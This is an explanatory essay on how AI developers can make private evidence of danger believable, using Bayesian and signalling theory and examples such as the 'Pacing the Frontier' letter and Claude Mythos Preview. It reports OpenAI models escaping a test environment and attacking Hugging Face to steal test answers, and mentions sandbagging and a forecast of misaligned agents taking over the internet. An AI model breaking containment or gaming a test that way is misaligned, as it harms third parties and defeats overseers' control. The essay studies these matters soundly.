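# How an AI developer can make its private evidence of danger believable to its board, governments and rivals

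## Why a developer's warning is hard to believe

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their models before anyone else can use them, so they are usually the first to learn what a new model can do, including anything dangerous. In 2026 senior people at several of them began to argue publicly that frontier development should slow down. They based part of their case on private evidence, meaning test results, internal data and incidents that the developer has seen and outsiders have not. The developer's board, governments and competing developers have to decide how seriously to take such a warning. They can't easily check it, and they know that the company has products to sell, rivals to hold off and an interest in how lawmakers write the rules.

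### What the developer sees

An episode from July 2026 illustrates the gap. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its production systems, contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own internal testing until days later. Two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased research system. Hugging Face had the traces of the attack, but OpenAI had the models, their instructions and the logs of what they did. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased system and restricted its own researchers' access to it. That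 was sensible containment, but it also means that anyone who wants to know how capable the system was has to rely on OpenAI to find out.

Test results are a less dramatic example. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 431* (2025) that developers routinely train a larger system, test it, and find it more useful and also more inclined to behave as if it knows that it is an AI system. He cites one published example, in the system card (the document a developer issues alongside a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The public learns of such findings after the developer has finished a model and chosen what to publish.

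Outsiders also have difficulty verifying the pace of a developer's own research, because AI R&D acceleration (AI systems speeding up AI research and development) happens mostly inside company codebases. In June 2026 Anthropic published research stating that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code it merged, but nobody outside the company can verify that figure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a judgement about every lab, though he has a full view only of his own. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he said he believed no lab had solved alignment (getting a model's goals to match what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

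Developers use a few standard tests, documents and evaluators to turn what they see into public claims. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, for example in cyber attack or biology. A risk report is the developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. A safety framework is a published policy on which findings trigger which safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation, such as the non-profit METR, that tests a developer's models or reviews its evidence. An embedded evaluator does this from within the company, with staff-like access. Governments also have testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

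By default, the developer picks the tests, writes the report, drafts the framework and decides whether a result has crossed one of its thresholds. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside safety experts told Fortune that the episode may have reached "critical", the top tier in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. The experts could read the framework but lacked the facts needed to apply it, and at the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode had reached that tier.

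### Three ways to explain a warning

If a developer announces that everyone must slow down, the simplest explanation is that the danger is real and the developer has seen it first.

A warning may also be a sincere false alarm, about a danger that turns out not to exist or to be much smaller than feared. The science of interpreting these tests is young. One Google DeepMind employee, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. The same limit applies to bad behaviour, since a model that misbehaves in a contrived test may not do so in the world. The possibility of a false alarm is easy to underrate because people tend to assume that sincere insiders know what they are talking about. Clark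 compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and finds, when the light goes on, that the creatures are real. A sceptic can believe that Clark's fear is sincere and still think he is mistaken about the danger.

The most discussed explanation is self-serving alarm, a warning that overstates danger to gain an advantage. Rules that a rich company can afford to follow may cripple a poorer one. Critics call this regulatory capture, when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. A general slowdown also keeps the leading company ahead. Warnings can attract customers too, because a product frightening enough to need government attention sounds worth buying.

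People sometimes use "sandbagging" to mean strategic conduct by a developer, such as holding back or misrepresenting what it has in order to influence others. AI researchers also use the word for a model deliberately underperforming on a test.

These explanations can overlap. Evidence about a developer's motive doesn't settle whether the danger exists, because a developer can profit from a true warning or sincerely give a false one. The public argument has nonetheless been mostly about motive. Economists have a formal theory of how far to discount the word of someone with a stake in being believed.

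### The charge of fear-mongering

The best-known version of the accusation dates from October 2025. Clark had just published his essay, in which he called today's AI systems a "real and mysterious creature", said he was deeply afraid, and noted that these systems were beginning to write non-trivial parts of their successors' code. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

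Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had backed, exempts companies with annual gross revenue under $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also said that damaging startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. These points address the complaint about startups fairly well, but they do less to address the suspicion that a company already spending heavily on safety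 would find such rules cheaper to meet than its large rivals would.

Others took sides, usually with a stake of their own. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, an investor whose firm Greylock has put money into Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who runs the competing developer xAI, endorsed Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" using one state to make law for the whole country. The journalist Reed Albergotti, who had no obvious interest in the outcome, thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) also reported the view of the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried but said the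 company still benefited from the worry. Clark had cited a published test result in his essay, but the people arguing did not address it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

If a warning is hard to believe because it comes from one company with its own interests, an obvious remedy is for several companies to give it together. Employees of the leading developers did roughly this on 28 July 2026, when they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of that day's signatory list, preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 within a day. The signers included Amodei, Clark, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

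The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that there was a real risk of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down on its own.

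Outsiders have some reason to take the letter seriously, because agreement among bitter competitors is hard to explain as a trick by one of them, and the signers included people whose own work would slow. But support was uneven. By one rough count that thezvi reproduced, with staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, and xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter officially, so it was not simply a revolt by staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

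The timing also made the letter harder to believe, because it came in a week when companies' positions on AI were easy to link to their commercial interests. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) listed that week's competing declarations. Four days before the letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a statement in favour of open models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. The day before the letter, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open models, which compete with the closed ones Anthropic sells.

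The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* collected critics' three main objections to the letter. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signers' companies "could just stop". Some saw an attempt by established firms to keep out competitors, which The Next Web fairly called an unproven charge. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter greatly understates the danger, criticised it from the opposite direction, calling it soft-pedalling and "a far cry from real candor".

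The policy researcher Tim Fist made the most useful criticism of the letter's credibility when he observed that it gave lawmakers no conclusive evidence about the risks or the pace of development. The letter was testimony from more than a thousand people that they were worried about things they could see and the reader could not. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, conceded as much when he called for more transparency about frontier training and about models in use inside the companies, since the public cannot decide democratically on information it doesn't have.

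### Amodei's essay and its reception

On 12 September 2026, Amodei made his call for a slowdown unconditional, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

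Outsiders can check some of these claims more easily than others. They can examine the attack to some extent, because the victim was another company and METR investigated. The evidence of acceleration comes largely from developers measuring themselves. Amodei offers the forecast as his own worry, not as a measured result.

His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
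- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, with due attention to how hard compliance is to verify.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and having third parties confirm that this has happened. He stressed that it does not mean halting training. That November, Amodei (2026) reported in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

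Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, and Musk, who had sided with Sacks a year earlier, posted "Dario is right". These endorsements were more limited than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

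President Trump rejected the idea outright. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that he called the concerns "a hoax", framed the matter as a race with China, and said the country needed no safeguard other than a strong and smart president. Huang has dismissed AI risks as overblown. Sacks, who had left his White House post, again spoke of regulatory capture. He also argued that if the unreleased models are that frightening, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and suggested that the companies feared lawsuits over the damage their products might do. China's foreign ministry rejected the parts of the plan meant to hold China back, and the state-backed Global Times saw a "Cold War" mentality in them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*.

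Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock market listing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto described interpretations of the essay ranging from a marketing ploy ahead of the listing to a proposal that was far too weak. The text was consistent with all of them, because the facts that would have shown which was right were mostly inside the companies.

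### What each audience has to decide

A developer's board has to decide whether to authorise the losses that slowing down would bring. Those losses are fairly certain and come early, in delayed products, lost customers and perhaps a postponed share sale. The harm avoided is uncertain, and nobody will see it if the slowdown works. Directors can ask for the private evidence, which gives them better access than anyone else outside management, but management prepares what they read.

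A government has to decide whether to act, and then whether to compel companies. Sacks argues that it need do neither, since any company that is frightened can stop. The letter's signers had already answered that no company can realistically stop while the others continue. The US government has the means to compel companies. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after finding similar capabilities in it. Trump boasted of "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these companies, but he did not believe this warning. A government that believes a false warning risks giving up a lead over China for nothing.

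A rival has to decide whether to stop too. It can check the warning better than the other audiences can, because it trains similar models and can look for the same danger in its own tests. It also has the most to lose from being fooled, because if it pauses, a competitor that keeps training will pull ahead. It gives up very little by agreeing in public. OpenAI had already paused parts of its own development after the Hugging Face attack, but in their posts neither Altman nor Musk committed his company to stop training anything.

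## When a warning from an interested party should change minds

People who distrust a speaker's motives can still learn something from what the speaker says. How much they should learn depends on how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this into a calculation. In its odds form the rule is:

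posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% belief means odds of 1 to 9. Prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved that one piece of evidence is more favourable to a claim than another, for every listener who is not already certain, if and only if its likelihood ratio is higher.

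### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's newest model is dangerous enough to justify a slowdown. The developer then warns that everyone must slow down. The official estimates that the developer would issue this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real. It would also issue the warning 50% of the time if there were no danger, because its staff can misread their tests and a slowdown might suit the company. The likelihood ratio is 90/50, or 1.8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 1.8 gives odds of 1/5, or a probability of about 17%.

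The same calculation works for other kinds of evidence. In the two middle rows of this table, the official has already heard the warning and starts from 17%. In the last row, the developer pauses its own work at heavy cost instead of only issuing a warning, so the official starts from 10%.

| What the official sees | Chance of seeing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
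|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare warning | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| The warning, then confirmation by an independent evaluator | 80% | 10% | 8 | 62% |
| The warning, then confirmation by an evaluator who saw only data the company selected | 80% | 40% | 2 | 29% |
| A costly pause | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% |

The differences come mostly from the third column. A developer facing a real danger is less likely to pause than to issue a warning, but a pause is far more persuasive because a developer that faced no danger would rarely pause.

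Multiplying the ratios for the warning and the confirmation is valid only if the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the developer's. If the evaluator reruns the developer's flawed test, it will repeat the developer's false alarm. In the extreme case, its confirmation adds nothing and belief stays at 17%.

If independent evaluators failed to confirm the warning, the official's estimate would, with these numbers, fall from 17% to about 4%, which is lower than before the developer spoke. A developer that doubts its own warning therefore has a reason to keep independent evaluators away.

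The official's prior belief also matters. An official who started at 1% would reach only about 13% after the warning and the independent confirmation, while one who started at 30% would reach 86%. The two officials could agree on the quality of the evidence and still disagree about what to do.

### Cheap talk

A bare warning is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that costs the speaker nothing and that the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such a statement can convey when the two sides want different things. In their model a sender knows some quantity and reports on it, and a receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Both want a stronger action when the quantity is higher, but the sender always wants a slightly stronger one than the receiver does. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender can't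 credibly report an exact figure, and can only indicate which of several ranges the figure lies in. Under some further assumptions, the messages become more informative as the two sides' interests come closer together. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

A simple case shows how the blurring happens. Suppose the danger is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. A government wants its response to equal the danger, while the developer wants a response that is 0.1 stronger. If the government believed exact figures, the developer would inflate them, and the government would learn to discount them. But two vague messages can remain credible. The developer says "mild" when the danger is below 0.3 and "serious" when it is above, and the government responds at the average of the range, which is 0.15 for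 "mild" and 0.65 for "serious".

Consider a developer that sees a danger of 0.25 and would like a response of 0.35. Calling the danger "serious" would bring a response of 0.65, while telling the truth brings a response of 0.15. The developer tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to what it wants. But the government still can't tell a danger of 0.35 from one of 0.95, since the developer would call both "serious". If the developer's bias grows to 0.25 or more, the government learns nothing from its message.

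The message is honest only because the developer fears an overreaction. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey, shows why a claim made without such a fear is uninformative. Every job applicant wants a higher wage, so every applicant would claim to be highly able, and employers would learn nothing from the claim. David Sacks sees Anthropic roughly this way, as a company that would want strict rules whether or not the danger was real. But a slowdown strict enough to bind Anthropic's rivals would probably bind Anthropic too, so it has some reason not to exaggerate without limit. The likelihood ratio of 1.8 in the example reflects a developer with these mixed incentives.

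Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh on settings in which a sender can use cheap talk to credibly rank several quantities, even when it can't credibly state the level of any one of them. For example, a developer that says it is more worried about its model's cyber abilities than its biological ones has to accept less alarm about biology to make its point about cyber attacks.

Several informed senders can also reveal more than one can, if their biases are small, because the receiver can compare their reports and respond to a mismatch in a way the senders dislike. Everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" signed the same text, so readers had no separate reports to compare.

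Cheap talk can also fail even when the speaker and listener have identical interests. Sobel points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker, knowing this, makes no effort to be informative. If a government treats all warnings as lobbying, developers have little reason to word them carefully.

### Evidence that a developer can show or withhold

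The problem changes if the developer has evidence that others can verify. Economists usually model this case by assuming that the sender can hide information but cannot lie about it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or make a true statement, such as "there are at least six". Buyers who hear "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the exact number. Economists call this unravelling. Whoever has the best evidence reveals it, which makes everyone who stays silent look worse, so whoever has the next-best evidence reveals it too,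 and so on down. Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman with data about a product, whose customers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

"Unfavourable" here means unfavourable to the case the sender is known to be making. It is natural to infer that a developer's test results are weaker than its warning if it calls for a slowdown but withholds them, and that its model is dangerous if it is keen to release the model but withholds the safety results. OpenAI was in something like the second position while it had yet to say whether the Hugging Face attack counted as "critical". By Grossman's reasoning, outsiders should assume the worst in such a case, although a company in the middle of an investigation may have other reasons for saying little.

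Silence is harder to interpret when the audience doesn't know whether the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it, a sender with evidence can pretend to have none, and a sender with none cannot prove it.

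Suppose again that the danger can be any number from 0 to 1, and that there is an even chance the developer has measured it. A developer that wants a slowdown wants the danger to look large. If it says nothing, the audience can't tell whether it measured a small danger or measured nothing, and settles on an estimate in between. The developer then does best to prove any danger above about 0.41 and stay quiet about anything smaller. If the audience is 90% sure that the measurement exists, the cut-off falls to about 0.24, and if the audience is certain, the developer has to reveal whatever it found. A developer that wants to release its model does the opposite. At even odds, it proves dangers below about 0.59 and stays quiet about larger ones. Outsiders therefore gain a lot from knowing which tests a developer has run, even before they know the results.

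Disclosure may also have a downside. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the standard result that senders stay quiet when their evidence falls below some threshold, because revealing it isn't worth the downside. For AI developers, the downside can be an information hazard, which is true information that could cause harm if it spread. For example, a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help someone else do it.

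In the textbook case, disclosure costs every sender the same, and those with the strongest evidence still come forward. With dangerous capabilities, the strongest evidence may be the most harmful to publish, so silence is as consistent with the worst case as with a bluff. But a cost of disclosure doesn't excuse unlimited secrecy. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that a cost only stops unravelling if it is large enough to offset the benefits of disclosing. If the developer could safely show its evidence to a few trusted people, the harm of publishing it is a poor reason for showing it to nobody.

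Unravelling can also stop because the audience has few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives the example of a policymaker choosing among a handful of alternatives. Suppose a government will order a slowdown if it estimates the danger at 0.6 or more, and will otherwise do nothing. A developer that wants the slowdown can choose to prove only that the danger is above 0.2. The average danger in that range is 0.6, so the government acts. A developer that has measured a danger of 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, because it already gets the slowdown. One that has measured 0.3 gets a slowdown the government would have refused if it had seen the measurement.

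Unravelling also depends on the audience being able to tell when something is missing. Milgrom noted that his result assumes buyers can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a salesman who has many pieces of data and a customer who can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones. The customer can allow for this by assuming that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported, but only if the customer knows how many pieces there are.

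If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An evaluator who sees only that result may well confirm it, even after an honest check. This is why the evaluator in the worked example confirmed 40% of false warnings when the company chose the data, compared with 10% when it did not.

The wording of a claim also affects whether anyone can check it. Grossman contrasted a diamond seller who states a stone's weight with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A third party can weigh the diamond, but the doctor's claim is too vague to verify. "Our model is dangerous" has much the same problem. A developer could instead say "Our model completed this specified attack in eight of ten runs," which can be checked provided that somebody else can repeat the test.

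### Actions that are expensive to copy

A developer can also persuade people by doing something that a dishonest developer would not find worthwhile. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, which Sobel's survey explains. Employers can't observe ability directly, but able workers find education easier, so these workers can get more of it than less able workers would find worthwhile. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the education isn't useful in the job. Even burning money can work as a signal if it hurts some people more than others or brings them less in return.

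Suppose being believed is worth $6 billion to a developer, perhaps because its rivals will then slow down too. A pause costs $4 billion if the developer has found a real danger, since it could not have sold much of the product safely anyway. If the model is fine, the same pause costs $10 billion in lost sales. Only a developer that has found a danger gains by pausing, so the pause is convincing. But if being believed were worth $12 billion, the developer would gain by pausing in either case, and the pause would not be evidence of danger. The audience therefore has to compare what the developer gives up with what it could gain by being believed. A market leader may gain a great deal from a general slowdown.

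Political scientists study the same problem between states and distinguish two ways of making a signal costly. The distinction is usually credited to James Fearon's 1997 work, and *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) uses it to compare threats with reassurances. A government ties its hands when it gives itself more to lose by going back on its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for breaking. It sinks costs when it spends something up front that it cannot recover, such as the money for fortifications. A government that means what it says loses nothing by tying its hands, because it never breaks the commitment, but it bears sunk costs whether or not it is honest.

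A developer could tie its hands by signing a contract under which it forfeits a large sum if it resumes training before an outside evaluator approves. It could sink costs by shelving a finished product. Yoder also reports Fearon's argument that if honest senders lose nothing by making a strong commitment, they will make the strongest one they can, so a weak commitment suggests doubt. By the same reasoning, a pledge to slow down that leaves the developer free to change its mind should make people more suspicious if the developer could have made a firmer pledge without giving up anything more.

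Honest developers may not have such easy options, however. Yoder argues that signals of reassurance tend to harm even honest senders. A state can look tough by building up its forces, which also helps it in a war, but disarming to look peaceful leaves it exposed to everyone else. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to send strong signals, and hostile ones can easily copy the weak signals that remain. Yoder bases this on the kinds of signals that earlier scholars have identified, and acknowledges that how often states use each type is an empirical question.

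The comparison between companies and states is imperfect but useful here. A developer calling for a general slowdown has to convince others that the danger is real and reassure them that it will not use their restraint to get ahead. Stopping first or opening its files would help reassure them, but it would also expose an honest developer to competitors that do neither. Yoder argues that a rising state has reason to cooperate while it is still weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behaviour reveals little about its intentions. The same might be true of a company that is behind its rivals or under close scrutiny from regulators.

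Sacks and Steven Sinofsky argue that frightened companies could simply stop. Their argument is a good one only if honest developers would usually be willing to stop alone. In the worked example, an honest developer that saw a real danger would pause 60% of the time, so a failure to pause lowers belief in its warning from 10% to between 4% and 5%. But suppose that pausing alone is so damaging that even an honest developer would do it only 10% of the time, and a dishonest one 1% of the time. A pause would still be strong evidence, raising belief from 10% to about 53%, but a failure to pause would lower it only to about 9%.

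### Biased advisers and past warnings

In the worked example, the official assumed that the developer leaned towards raising the alarm. A warning from someone who leans the other way should count for more. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a decision-maker can benefit from consulting a biased adviser, because advice that goes against the adviser's known bias is hard to explain except by the facts. Suppose a chip company's chief executive, who profits when AI grows quickly, would call for a slowdown 30% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 15, so that one statement would raise the official's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to just over 62%, slightly higher than the developer's warning and the independent evaluator raised it together.

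Calvert's argument also implies that someone who already leans towards one option may gain most from an adviser who leans the same way, because that adviser's dissent could change their mind. An administration that opposes a slowdown would learn little from another warning by Anthropic, but much more if Sacks told it to slow down.

People disagree about whether developers are more inclined to exaggerate danger or play it down, since a company that might gain from a slowdown also has products to sell. An observer who thinks the sales motive is stronger might expect a developer to warn only 40% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not. For that observer, the warning alone raises a 10% belief in the danger to about 47%, not 17%. Much of the dispute between Anthropic's defenders and its critics comes from this disagreement about motives.

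A developer's record can help the official decide how much weight to give its warning. Suppose the official thinks there is an even chance that the developer is honest. An honest developer warns 90% of the time if there is danger and 10% of the time if there is not. A self-serving one warns 90% of the time in either case. Averaging the two gives the rates used in the worked example, which are 90% if there is danger and 50% if there is not.

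Now suppose the developer raises an alarm that later proves false. The official's confidence in the developer's honesty drops from 50% to 10%, and the next warning would raise a 10% belief that there is danger to only about 11%. A correct warning does nothing for the developer's reputation in this example, because a self-serving developer would have given it too. Staying quiet when there is no danger does help. Doing so once raises confidence in the developer's honesty to 90%, and its next warning would then raise the same 10% belief to about 36%. So a developer builds credibility partly by saying that a model is not dangerous when it could have said otherwise.

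In Joel Sobel's 1985 model of credibility, a listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth for a long time to earn trust, then mislead the listener when the stakes are high enough. A developer's good record on small matters is therefore weaker support for a request as large as slowing down a whole industry. Concern for reputation can also make an honest developer hold back a true warning that might look self-interested. In a later survey, Sobel concludes that reputation can make signals either more or less informative, depending on the application.

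It may also be hard to tell which past alarms about AI were false. If developers slow down and nothing terrible happens, the danger may have been imaginary or the slowdown may have prevented it. Dario Amodei's forecast of a destructive botnet has a time limit of six to twelve months, but if the industry acts on his warning and no botnet appears, both his critics and his supporters will be able to claim they were right.

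### Sincere and advantaged at once

A developer can be sincere and also benefit from a slowdown, and an official using Bayes' rule does not have to decide which motive is the true one. Motive matters only if it changes how likely the developer is to warn when there is danger or when there is none, and it mainly affects the second. Suppose Sacks is right and Anthropic would warn just as often whether or not there is danger. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the official should stay at 10%. Proof of a selfish motive would justify ignoring the warning, but it would not be evidence that the models are safe. To treat the warning as evidence of safety, a critic would have to establish the much stranger claim that Anthropic is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

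Proof of sincerity has a similar limit. Sobel's survey cites experiments in which some people are reluctant to lie even when they would gain by it, so it would be too cynical to assume every interested speaker is bluffing. But an honest developer can still be wrong. If its staff misread their tests half the time when a model is harmless, the warning has the same ratio of 1.8 as before. In most of the models above, the sender knows the truth, but developers know only what their tests show. They may also have trouble explaining what they found. Grossman observed that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training before he could explain his research on ulcers, and directors and legislators can be in a similar position to that patient.

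To be believed, then, a developer needs evidence that people would seldom see if there were no danger. Outsiders should be able to check it, and it should come from someone whose errors and interests are independent of the developer's. It should also be hard to fake, and complete enough to show what else the developer tested and found. A single piece of evidence rarely has all these properties. Outsiders may be able to repeat a published demonstration without knowing how many less alarming ones the developer left out. A pause is hard to fake, but a developer that has misread its own tests may pause just as readily as one that has read them correctly.

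## Demonstrations that outsiders can check

A developer that wants people to believe a warning can show them what its model does. How persuasive this is depends on how much of the demonstration the developer controls. An outsider should be able to see the effect and repeat it, preferably without the developer's help. The outsider also needs a way to rule out staging. A developer can stage a demonstration without saying anything false, for example by running a test fifty times and presenting the best run, giving the model hints that an attacker wouldn't have, or choosing an unusually weak target.

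The weakest kind of demonstration is a published score from a test the developer ran in private. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6% for its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. Newport objected in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that companies can tune models to such tests, and that outsiders could hardly judge the improvement while the model stayed private. He thought the gain looked like solid incremental progress. Someone more alarmed could reply that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and the scores alone can't settle which of them is right.

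A witnessed test is better, because the developer still runs the model but an outsider watches or reviews the records. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built one such test, called ExploitBench. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its own models on it and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This makes it hard to misreport a run, but it offers less protection against a developer that makes extra runs and doesn't disclose them.

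Having the outsider design and run the test is better still. The developer then can't choose the target or drop failed attempts. But it still supplies the model, and the test may be easier than the real task.

The most persuasive demonstration is an effect in the world, such as a model finding a flaw in widely used software that the software's maintainers then confirm and fix. Nobody has to take the developer's word that the flaw exists. But the fix doesn't show how much help the model had or how many wrong guesses came first, so a test that outsiders run is often a better way to measure the model's abilities.

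### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the fullest example so far, because outsiders checked it in all of these ways. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, that such abilities would soon spread, and that it would not release the model to the general public.

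Claims about software flaws are unusually easy to check because a program's maintainers can reproduce the flaw on their own machines and write a fix. Anthropic described three examples that maintainers had already fixed: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg; and a group of flaws in the core of Linux. For many unfixed flaws, it published only cryptographic hashes, which are codes that people could later check the details against. The three examples are good evidence that the model could find flaws people had missed for decades, but because the company chose them, they don't show how often it succeeded.

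Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided the best early confirmation. It had been using Anthropic's models to look for flaws since February. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had helped to identify. Similar work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* reported that 180 of the 271 flaws were rated high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

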